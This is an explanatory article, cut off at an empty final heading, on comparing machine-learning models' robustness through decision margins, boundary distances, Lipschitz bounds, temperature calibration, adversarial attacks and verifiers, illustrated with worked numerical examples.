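# Comparing the robustness of two models by their decision margins

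## What a decision margin is and what accuracy leaves out

A decision margin measures how close a machine-learning model is to changing its answer on a particular input. One measure is how far the model's score for its top answer exceeds its scores for the others. Another is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the answer. Engineers use margins to compare models, often when a new or smaller model is about to replace an existing one. They usually make that choice by accuracy, the share of test inputs a model gets right, but accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether its margin is small or large. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy even if it is much easier to make one of them give a wrong answer.

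### From input to decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one option from a fixed list. The input might be a photograph, a heartbeat recording or a paragraph of text, and it reaches the model as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. From those numbers the model computes one raw score for each option. Such a raw score is a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For options with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of option i is

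pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's decision is the option with the highest logit. This is also the most probable option, because a larger logit always gives a larger probability.

Each time a language model adds to a text, it chooses a token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of words and word fragments. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four. A customer-support agent receives the text "refund order please" and can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Margins describe the choice of a greedy decoder, which always takes the highest-scoring token and here looks up the order. A sampling decoder draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same input can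 lead to different answers on different runs.

According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), evaluators commonly take a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question to be the option letter with the highest next-token probability. A question with options A to D then becomes a four-way classification with four logits, much like the task of an ordinary classifier. Some evaluators instead let the model write freely and have a second model extract its choice, which leaves no single set of option logits from which to compute a margin.

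Every possible input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input. The classifier divides this space into regions and gives the same answer to every point in a region. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two leading options tie. The farther an input is from this boundary, the more it must change to get a different answer.

### Output margin, top-two margin and boundary distance

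The output margin is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the others. If option k is correct for input x, then

m(x) = zₖ(x) − max zⱼ(x), with the maximum taken over every j other than k.

The model classifies x correctly if and only if the output margin is positive, and the inputs at which it equals zero form the decision boundary of the correct class (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*). In the refund example, if looking up the order is the right move, the output margin is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15. If the agent should have asked for clarification, the output margin is 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is negative because the agent chose the wrong action.

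The top-two margin is the gap between the model's first and second choices, whether or not the first is correct. It is never negative, and engineers can compute it on unlabelled inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026) measure it in logits in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, while Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measure it in probabilities in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. The units matter because the probability gap also depends on the other options. The refund decision has a top-two margin of 1.15 in logits and 0.435 in probabilities. If the two weakest options were removed, the logit gap would stay at 1.15, but the probability gap would rise to about 0.52 because the two leading options would then share all the probability.

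Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the model's decision. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) equivalently defines it as the largest radius around the input within which the decision stays the same. Measuring the size of a change to many numbers at once requires a rule, called a norm. The most common norm in this literature is the largest change to any single pixel. Another is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 100 pixels each change by 0.01, the size is 0.01 by the largest-pixel rule and 0.1 by the Euclidean one, so a boundary distance can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. The measure suits images and sensor readings, whose numbers can change by tiny amounts. Text changes a whole token at a time, which is one reason comparisons of language models rely on gaps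 between logits or probabilities.

Output margin is measured in logits, while boundary distance is measured in the input space. Suppose a model takes a single number x as input, and the output margin of the correct option is 4x − 2. At x = 0.8 the output margin is 1.2. The decision changes at x = 0.5, so the boundary distance is 0.3. A second model with an output margin of 40x − 20 has the same boundary and boundary distance, but its output margin at x = 0.8 is 12, because the scale of a model's logits can vary without changing any decision.

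The term "margin" has no single meaning in the field. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns that authors use it interchangeably for gaps between outputs, distances in input space and distances among the model's internal representations. Definitions can differ even within input space. *MMA Training* (2018) defines the margin as the smallest change that makes the answer wrong, so an input the model already gets wrong has a margin of zero. Under the definition that Ngnawé and colleagues use, such an input has a positive distance to the boundary, just as a correctly classified one does. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2025) uses "output margin" for the ratio of two options' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the gap between the options' logits.

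### Five inputs, two models

In this invented example, two image classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same five images. Both get the first four right and give the same wrong answer on the fifth. The table lists each boundary distance in the largest-pixel norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Input | Answer of both models | Boundary distance, A | Boundary distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.05 |
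| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | right | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is 4/5, or 80 percent, for both models. Robust accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of inputs a model gets right under every allowed change up to a stated size. An input counts only if the model gets it right unchanged and its boundary distance exceeds that size. At a change of 0.2, all four of A's right answers qualify, so its robust accuracy is still 80 percent. B loses inputs 1 and 2 and falls to 2/5, or 40 percent. At 0.35, B falls to zero while A stays at 80 percent. At 0.02, both models have a robust accuracy of 80 percent. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the size of change, and a robustness curve plots robust accuracy across the whole range of sizes.

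The models tie at 80 percent because accuracy ignores the size of each distance. If a distance is positive where the model is right and negative where it is wrong, accuracy is the share of distances that are positive. B's +0.05 on the first image therefore counts as much as A's +0.60. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of that share, but accuracy would still ignore the sizes.

Model A misclassifies input 5, and the image lies 0.50 from A's decision boundary, farther than any of B's correctly classified images lie from B's boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that guaranteed stability does not imply correctness, since a model that is confidently wrong at an input may also be confidently wrong all around it. Averaging boundary distances over all five images would therefore give A credit for its error. Robust accuracy avoids this by counting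 only answers that are both correct and stable.

These distances are hard to measure in practice because checking every allowed change to an image is generally computationally intractable for a deep network. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for a change that makes the model fail. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model is right and is proved to stay right under every allowed change, gives a lower bound. Proof methods are usually conservative, so the radius they can guarantee is often smaller than the true boundary distance.

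Suppose an attack on B at size 0.2 finds a change that makes B misclassify input 1 but misses the one that exists for input 2. B's measured robust accuracy is then 60 percent, but the true figure is 40. Suppose also that a proof method applied to A can guarantee a radius of only 0.15 for input 1 but more than 0.2 for inputs 2, 3 and 4. A's certified accuracy at size 0.2 is then 60 percent, but its true robust accuracy is 80. Anyone who compared these two figures would conclude that the models are equally robust, even though A withstands changes of that size on four images and B on only two.

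### Changing the input and changing the model

Robust accuracy and boundary distance show which of two fixed models better withstands changes to its inputs. When someone alters the model instead, the inputs stay fixed and the decision boundary moves, so the question becomes on which inputs the decision changes. A small gap between the top two logits is a warning sign here too, because a slight shift in the logits can reverse their order. *MCEL* (2026) uses this top-two margin to measure how well a decision survives errors in the network's own parameters.

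A flip is a decision that differs between two models on the same input. Counts of flips need a label showing which flips they include, because some authors count only some of them. Dutta and colleagues, for example, count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but not from one wrong option to another. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong.

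The two questions can have quite different answers for the same pair of models. Suppose B is an update of A. B makes the same decisions as A on all five images, so a check for changed decisions would pass the update, even though robust accuracy at 0.2 has halved. An update can also change several decisions and leave robust accuracy the same.

Four kinds of change give rise to most such comparisons.

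- Updating replaces a model with a newer version, usually from the same family. Sheng and Lu point out that a better average says little about any individual input.
- Quantising stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for instance 4 or 8 in place of 16.
- Pruning removes weights, units or whole layers that contribute little to the output.
- Distilling trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model.

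Quantisation, pruning and distillation are the most common ways to fit a language model onto a phone or another small device, according to Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*. They estimate that a model with seven billion parameters needs about 13 gigabytes of memory with 16-bit numbers and about 4 gigabytes with 4-bit numbers. Baninajjar and colleagues have medical devices in mind, such as wearables that use a compact version of a larger network to detect epileptic seizures. The buyer wants to know whether the compact network still detects the seizures that the original detected, and equal accuracy does not establish that.

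### Why both models need the same inputs

Some inputs are hard for nearly every model. In the table, images 1 and 2 lie closer to the boundary than images 3 and 4 in both models. Suppose one tester measures A on images 1 and 2 and B on images 3 and 4. The average distances are 0.65 and 0.275, so A leads by 0.375. A second tester swaps the images and finds a lead of 0.775. If they had measured both models on the same images and subtracted B's distance from A's for each image, the differences would have been 0.55, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60, so they would have found almost the same lead whichever images they chose.

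Statisticians call this a paired design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the design's advantage to removing shared item difficulty, and adds that evaluations must be paired from the start because two averages are not enough to recover the item-by-item differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice because two models' scores on the same question tend to be correlated. Pairing improves precision, and flips also require it, because a flip is defined by two decisions on the same input.

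The same requirement holds for altered copies of an input. Suppose that both models make some mistakes when an image changes by up to 0.2. Testing each model separately can show this, but not whether they fail on the same altered images. A may fail only where B also fails, in which case A is right whenever B is, or each may fail where the other succeeds. Baninajjar and colleagues conclude that one has to compare the two networks' outputs at each point in the region around an input, because tracking their decisions separately cannot distinguish these cases.

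## Choosing a margin that means the same in both models

Output margins take the least computation to collect. A model computes its logits whenever it answers, so one run of each model over the test set gives both margins for every input, whereas estimating a boundary distance takes a search around each input. But logits have no fixed unit. Subtracting one model's output margin from the other's is informative only if a difference of one logit means the same in both models, and ordinary training does not ensure that.

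### Why logits have no common unit

Multiplying all logits by ten makes every output margin ten times larger without changing any decision, as in the earlier pair of one-number models. In the refund example, it would raise the margin from 1.15 to 11.5 and the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to above 0.9999.

Ordinary training can have the same effect. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) studies networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by ten in these networks multiplies all logits by ten. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights keep lowering this loss without changing any decision on those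 examples.

The training loss also affects the size of the logit margin. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compares networks trained with cross-entropy and networks trained with squared error, which pulls the outputs towards 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Over ten runs, the mean logit margin was 2.69 with cross-entropy and 0.49 with squared error. But the networks with larger margins were almost no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. In both kinds of network, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 84 percent of the time.

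The model with the larger output margin can even be the one whose boundary is closer to the input. Two toy models, A and C, unrelated to the image classifiers above, each take a single number x as input and choose between two options. The output margin of the correct option is x in model A and 10(x − 0.8) in model C.

| At x = 1 | Output margin | Decision changes at | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
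| Model A | 1 | x = 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 2 | x = 0.8 | 0.2 |

Model C has twice the output margin, but model A withstands a change five times as large.

### From output margin to boundary distance

The two toy models differ in how fast the logit gap changes as the input changes. Let g(x) be the gap between the logits of the chosen option and a rival, and suppose that g changes by at most L for each unit of change to the input, in a stated norm. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. At any point z where the two options tie, g(z) = 0, so

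g(x) = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L × (distance from x to z).

This holds for every such point, including the nearest one. Dividing by L gives

boundary distance ≥ g(x) / L.

With more than two options, the same argument applies to each rival, and the smallest result is the bound. Model A has L = 1 and model C has L = 10, so their bounds are 1 and 0.2. These equal the true distances because both gaps are straight lines. When the gap is a curve, L is set by the steepest part, and the bound can fall far below the true distance.

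Many papers state L for the whole list of logits instead of one gap. The divisor is then larger, because the winning logit can fall while a rival rises. If the list moves by a Euclidean distance d, the gap can close by as much as √2 × d, so the bound becomes margin / (√2 × L). In Brau and colleagues' general formula, the divisor is 2L if changes to the input and the logits are both measured by the largest change in any single entry.

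Dividing all logits by a number T divides both the margin and L by T, so this ratio does not change. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that rescaling logits can correct a model's probabilities but cannot make the model more robust.

The ratio would settle most comparisons if L were easy to find, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. A faster substitute is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, which gives an upper bound on L that is often enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports an extreme case for a language model with 145 million parameters, whose layer weights are limited so that the bound is known in advance. A version with a bound of 10 reached an accuracy of 21.2 percent, against 39.4 percent for the baseline. Matching the baseline required looser limits,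 which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Dividing a margin by that number gives a guarantee that is valid but far too small to be useful.

Loose bounds on L are especially harmful in a comparison. If the estimate of L is five times too large for one model and fifty times too large for the other, the ratio of margin to L favours the first model tenfold. Peleg and Hein criticise earlier work that divided margins by the product of the layers' weight norms. That product can work for networks of the same architecture, but it tends to overestimate L more as the layers get wider, so it penalises wide networks. Peleg and Hein instead use the steepest slope found at any training or test input. This estimate is closer, but the slope may be steeper elsewhere, so the result no longer guarantees a minimum distance. For feedforward networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives strict upper bounds on L that hold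 within a region of inputs and are tighter than bounds for all inputs.

### When output margins rank inputs correctly

The missing unit matters less for finding the fragile inputs of a single model, where it is enough that a smaller margin goes with a smaller boundary distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its top-two logit margins rank all inputs in the same order as its boundary distances do.

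They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every size of change, some cut-off on the margin separates the inputs that such a change can flip from those it cannot. In a margin-consistent model, ordering inputs by margin gives the same order as ordering them by distance from the boundary. The largest margin among the inputs within a given distance therefore works as the cut-off, because every input farther away has a larger margin. If the two orders disagree, there are two inputs such that input 1 lies farther from the boundary than input 2 but its margin is no larger. For a change equal in size to input 2's distance, any cut-off that flags input 2 also flags input 1, which a change of that size cannot flip.

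Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image classifiers trained with the aim of making them robust, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They estimated boundary distances for 10,000 test images using an attack that looks for the nearest change of decision. They then compared the ranking of images by margin with the ranking by estimated distance, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Thirty of the 32 models scored between 0.68 and 0.85, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 84 to 93 percent of pairs. Five more models on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and ten CIFAR-10 models trained against Euclidean changes scored between 0.63 and 0.80.

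The two exceptions scored 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods that work directly on boundary distances, one from *MMA Training* and the other from Xu, Sun and colleagues. The second model also had one of the highest robust accuracies in the group, and across all the models the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. A good robustness score is therefore not evidence that a model's output margins rank its inputs correctly. A small L is not evidence either, because it only limits each margin to at most L times the input's boundary distance. An input close to the boundary can reach its limit while a more distant input falls far below its own, so the closer input can have the larger margin.

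These results cover only robustly trained models. In an ordinary network, nearly every image may lie so close to the boundary that the order of the distances means little. The authors also warn that very long training might weaken the relation, because the network's internal representations of all images in a class can converge towards a single point.

### Why consistency within each model is not enough

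Margin consistency means that a model's margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances to the decision boundary. It does not guarantee that equal margins in two models correspond to equal distances. Toy models A and C are both perfectly margin-consistent on correctly classified inputs, but a boundary distance of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of 0.5 in A and 5 in C.

The real classifiers differ almost as much. For each one, Ngnawé and colleagues found the margin cut-off that catches 95 percent of the images whose decision can flip when pixels change by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range. Among the CIFAR-10 models this cut-off ran from 1.20 to 11.04. The models at the two ends share an architecture, have similar accuracy and are both fairly margin-consistent:

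| | Lowest cut-off | Highest cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Margin cut-off for changes of 8/255 | 1.20 | 11.04 |
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 80.2% | 81.9% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 51.1% | 36.9% |

An image with a margin of 5 would count as safe in the first model but fragile in the second. The model with the larger scale is less robust, so comparing raw margins could easily make it look more robust. For the same reason, Ngnawé and colleagues advise against using a fixed cut-off and instead tune the cut-off for each model.

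### A change of scale that left most decisions alone

The scale can also change between a model and a smaller version of itself. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass. Khan and Tiwari deleted layers, starting nearest the output, without retraining the model. They compared each shortened model with the original on 1,494 synthetic items, such as support tickets to be sorted, and counted a flip whenever the two models' top options differed, regardless of whether either was correct.

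With eight layers gone, only 36 decisions flipped, or 2.4 percent, and accuracy slipped from 87.3 to 86.9 percent. The probabilities, however, changed drastically. On average 61 percent of the probability moved from one option to another. The best-fitting straight line for the margins was

new margin = 0.11 × old margin − 0.18.

On the kinds of item Laya was trained on, the median margin was 5.7, so the top option was about 300 times as likely as the runner-up. The line maps that margin to 0.45, which makes the top option only about 1.6 times as likely. The shortened model had kept nearly all of its answers, but someone looking only at its margins would think it was about to change most of them.

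The line is only a rough summary. It accounts for 55 percent of the variation in the new margins and predicts that 11.6 percent of decisions should flip. The scale also does not shrink steadily as more layers are deleted. With four layers deleted, the slope was still 1.00 but margins had dropped by about 1.3 each, so no single correction would work for every number of deleted layers.

The low flip rate does not hold for every input or every model either. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, deleting the same eight layers changed 24.2 percent of decisions. The original model was right on only 37 percent of these questions, and its top two options were often nearly tied. In a similar model built on a different base network, deleting six layers changed 21.4 percent of decisions over all items, compared with 3.7 percent in Laya. The position of the deleted layers matters most, since removing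 just Laya's first layer changed 70 percent of its decisions on the synthetic items.

### Fitting a temperature

If the two models differ mostly in the scale of their logits, dividing all logits by a single number, the temperature T, can correct the difference. A temperature below 1 enlarges the margins, a temperature above 1 shrinks them, and neither changes a decision. Evaluators usually choose T to calibrate the model, so that, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, they group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

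Khan and Tiwari fitted the temperature T in two ways. One method used labelled items, and the other used no labels and chose the T that brought the shortened model's probabilities closest to the original's on the same items. For both methods, they fitted T on eight of their nine item sets and tested it on the ninth, holding out each set in turn. The original model's calibration error was 5.9 percent.

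| Top layers deleted | Decisions changed | T fitted with labels | Error before | Error after, with labels | Error after, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.21 | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.83 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.24 | 39.2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.09 | 55.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.03 | 59.6% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 40.6% | 0.02 | 34.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

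At eight layers, dividing by 0.09 multiplies every margin by about eleven, which nearly reverses the shrinkage. The typical margin rises from 0.45 to 5.0, close to the original 5.7. At twelve layers, this correction fails because the decisions have changed.

A temperature also depends on the inputs used to fit it. One of the nine sets had answer options that were not in Laya's training data. On that set, the model with six layers deleted still had an error of 14.8 percent after repair with labels and 7.1 percent after repair without them, compared with 7.5 percent for the original model. On the public benchmarks, the repair with labels raised the error slightly, from 7.5 to 9.0 percent. The original model is overconfident on those questions, and the shortened model's flat probabilities had happened to offset that overconfidence.

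When one model is matched to another without labels, inputs on which the two disagree can distort the fitted temperature. Suppose there are two options, and the new model chooses one to which the old model gives a probability below one half. No temperature can reverse the new model's choice, so the closest it can come to the old probabilities is a tie, which requires an infinite temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that such inputs push the fitted temperature too high when they match a chat model to the base model from which it was trained. They state that the best temperature for such inputs is infinite with any number of options, but with three or more it can be finite. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the exact condition in *SupportCal*. A finite best temperature exists only if the average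 of the new model's logits, weighted by the old model's probabilities, exceeds their unweighted average when both are averaged over the inputs.

Luo, Wang and colleagues address this by fitting T only on inputs where the models agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a chat model, this cut the average calibration error on a broad knowledge test from 23.68 to 8.60 percent, slightly better than the 9.75 percent they reached with labels. But dropping the disagreements can discard much of the data. In the model pairs that Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9 percent on medical questions and 46.7 percent on mathematical ones. They keep the disagreements but give more weight to those where the new model's answer is also plausible under the old model and other base models. Across twelve models on the medical questions, this lowered the average error from 6.65 to about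 5.1 percent.

Even when two classifiers are perfectly calibrated, the same logit margin can guarantee different distances to the decision boundary. Chiron and colleagues trained image classifiers under different limits on L and found the best calibration at a limit of about 32. They could also calibrate a classifier with a limit of 1 by multiplying its logits by about 1.85 after training. Confidence means much the same in both classifiers, but by the bound with √2, a logit margin of 1 guarantees a Euclidean boundary distance of at least 0.022 in the first and 0.38 in the rescaled second, about 17 times as large.

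### Choosing among the measures

Fitted temperatures are useful for questions about confidence, such as whether an update will push more answers below the threshold at which a person takes over. They work for text as well as images and take little computation to fit. Where labels exist, fitting each model to the labels is safer than fitting one model to the other, because disagreements between the models distort the second kind of fit more. The inputs used for fitting should resemble those the models will run on.

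A quicker correction divides the output margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) calls this the difference of logits ratio. In the refund example, the ratio is 1.15 / 1.5, or 0.77, and multiplying all logits by ten leaves it unchanged. It requires no fitting, but it depends on the third option, which may be irrelevant to the choice between the first two.

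Ranking the inputs by margin within each model removes the effect of any rescaling that keeps their order, even one that stretches large margins more than small ones. Comparing the two rankings shows whether the same inputs have the smallest margins in both models, which helps when engineers can examine only a few hundred inputs by hand. The rankings cannot show which model is more robust, because the average rank is the same for every model tested on the same inputs.

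Dividing the margin by the model's local sensitivity relates it to changes in the input. The simplest version divides by the slope of the logit gap at the input. This is exact for the toy models but only approximate where the gap curves. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, instead measure how far the logits move when an image is changed in a specified way, such as by a slight blur or a two-degree rotation. They prove that a change can flip the decision only if the top-two margin is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of that movement.

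They use this to build a cut-off that needs neither labels nor L. They apply the changes to a set of calibration images, record the largest movement for each image, multiply it by √2, and take a value that about 95 percent of the images stay below. For a new image, there is then at most a 5 percent chance that its margin exceeds the cut-off and its decision also flips. The guarantee held in all 84 runs. An engineer can compute such a cut-off for each of two models and divide every margin by its own model's cut-off, which cancels the scale. The result covers only the chosen changes and only images like those used for calibration. The changes need to be chosen carefully, because their size in pixels doesn't reliably predict their effect. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images half as far as brightening did but flipped 21.7 percent of decisions, while brightening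 flipped 2.8 percent.

Boundary distance is the most direct measure of whether one model withstands larger changes than another. Both models' distances are in units of the input, so they can be compared directly once the norm is fixed. Measuring them requires a search around each image, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. For margin-consistent models, Ngnawé and colleagues do less searching by attacking only 500 random images. They use these images to find the margin cut-off that matches a given size of change, then apply that cut-off to the rest of the test set. This gave accurate estimates of robust accuracy for the strongly consistent models but not for the two exceptions.

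## Measuring how far an input lies from the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a deep network, testers can usually find only upper and lower bounds on that distance. If altering an input changes the decision, the size of the alteration is an upper bound. A proof that no alteration below a certain size changes the decision makes that size a lower bound. To compare two models fairly, testers need to know which bound each figure represents.

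### The linear case

Suppose that a classifier has two options and that the gap between their logits is g(x) = w·x + b. Here w holds one weight for each pixel, and w·x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. The boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0. The gap closes fastest when the input moves directly against w, and each unit of Euclidean distance in that direction closes it by ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of w. Therefore

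boundary distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖.

For a two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.8), with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the gap w·x + b is 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6. The nearest boundary point is (0.24, 0.32), where the gap is 0.72 + 1.28 − 2 = 0.

In the largest-pixel norm, every pixel can move by the full amount at once, so the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7. The distance is 3/7, or about 0.43. Lowering both pixels by this amount brings the image to the boundary.

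With more than two options, an input's distance from the decision boundary is the smallest of its distances to the boundaries with each rival. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. If the chosen option scores 1 higher than the runner-up and their weight difference has length 5, that boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. If it scores 2 higher than a third option and their weight difference has length 20, that boundary is 2/20 = 0.1 away.

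### Why exact distances are out of reach for deep networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the whole network is a linear function as long as none of them switches between the two. The distance formula for linear models works within one piece, but the nearest boundary may lie in another. A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns.

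Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a change of a given size can flip a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete. Because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, they can build one whose decision flips only for inputs that satisfy a given formula. A fast exact attack would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem with no known fast method. The result concerns the worst case and leaves open how hard the problem is for a particular trained network.

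The exact distance can be hard to compute in practice, even for small networks. Marro and Lombardi ran an exact solver on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, allowing up to two hours for the main run on each image. The solver failed to determine the distance for about 12 percent of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 16 percent from CIFAR-10.

### Upper bounds from a search

A minimum-size attack searches for the smallest change that flips the decision.

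DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is the classic example, and it builds on the linear formula. It computes the logit gaps and their slopes at the current input, treats the network as linear, and moves to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation. It then repeats these steps from the new point until the decision changes.

Suppose the input is one number and the gap is g(x) = x² − 0.25. The boundary point nearest x = 1 is x = 0.5, so the true distance is 0.5.

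| Step | Position | Gap | Slope | Move towards boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 2.000 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.141 | 1.250 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.013 | 1.025 | 0.012 |

The moves add up to just under 0.5, which leaves the input just short of the boundary. DeepFool increases the total by 2 percent to cross it and returns 0.51, a valid upper bound on the distance. The first move alone, 0.375, gives no bound. It is too small here because the gap flattens toward the boundary, but it would be too large if the gap grew steeper. *Does simple trump complex?* by Brooks, Davel and Mouton describes training methods that use this one-step estimate because it takes little computation, and others that run a repeated search to get a more precise distance.

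DeepFool always heads for the boundary that looks nearest from where it stands, so it can miss a closer one. Newer attacks keep searching after their first success. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, adapt a strong fixed-size attack, Auto-PGD, so that it looks for the smallest change:

1. Estimate the distance with the linear formula and use it as the starting radius.
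2. Move the image in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and pull it back if it leaves the radius.
3. If the model is now wrong, keep the change if it is the smallest so far and shrink the radius towards the size of the smallest change. If the model is still right, enlarge the radius.
4. Repeat with ever smaller adjustments. At set checkpoints, halve the step length and restart from the best altered image.

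They run this attack and several others from random starting points and towards different wrong answers. For each image, they keep the smallest change that any run finds. Their largest budget is 12,000 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately.

### How far attacks miss the true distance

Marro and Lombardi could compare attacks with exact distances because their networks were small. The smallest change found by any of seven attacks was on average 4.1 percent larger than the true distance on MNIST and 2.2 percent larger on CIFAR-10, and a straight line related the two distances almost perfectly. If errors were always this small, they could not reverse the order of two models whose distances differ by 20 percent. But these averages leave out images whose exact distance the solver could not determine, and none of the networks classified more than 56 percent of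 CIFAR-10 images correctly.

For larger networks, recent studies compare an attack with the best result from a pool of attacks. By this measure, the 12,000-pass combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* scored above 98 percent on each of 13 models that were not used to design it. Such a score means that the other attacks in the pool rarely did better, but all of them could still miss the same nearby boundary.

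There is some evidence that common attacks miss by a lot. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the lowest output margin anywhere within a fixed distance of an image. Projected gradient descent, the usual attack, often stops at a point where no small step lowers the margin, although a much lower margin exists elsewhere. The paper's optimiser found much lower margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This shows how the attack's search fails, but an error in the margin doesn't translate directly into an error in the distance.

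### Lower bounds from a verifier

A verifier tries to prove that no change to an input up to a given size flips the decision. The verifier that Li and colleagues built computes a lower bound on the output margin over the region of allowed changes, and it searches that region for an input with a low margin. If the lower bound is positive, the decision is safe. If the search finds an input with a negative margin, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU that might switch within the region, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each again.

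Repeating this check for different perturbation sizes gives a distance instead of a yes-or-no answer. If a size is safe, all smaller sizes are safe too, so a binary search can halve the remaining range with each check. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this for quantised networks with fewer than 900 neurons. Because the input pixels take only whole-number values, the search can find the exact largest safe size. For most networks, it stops earlier, at the largest size the verifier could prove safe.

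The certified radius depends on the verifier as well as the model. *FocusBranch* (2026), which limits how many pixels may change, reports proofs for 99.8 percent of candidate cases with three changed pixels but 86.6 percent with five. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), the earlier method α-CROWN gives extremely loose bounds for Euclidean changes, especially on large networks. A large model can therefore have a smaller certified radius than a small one merely because the verifier works less well on it.

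### Lower bounds from a smoothed classifier

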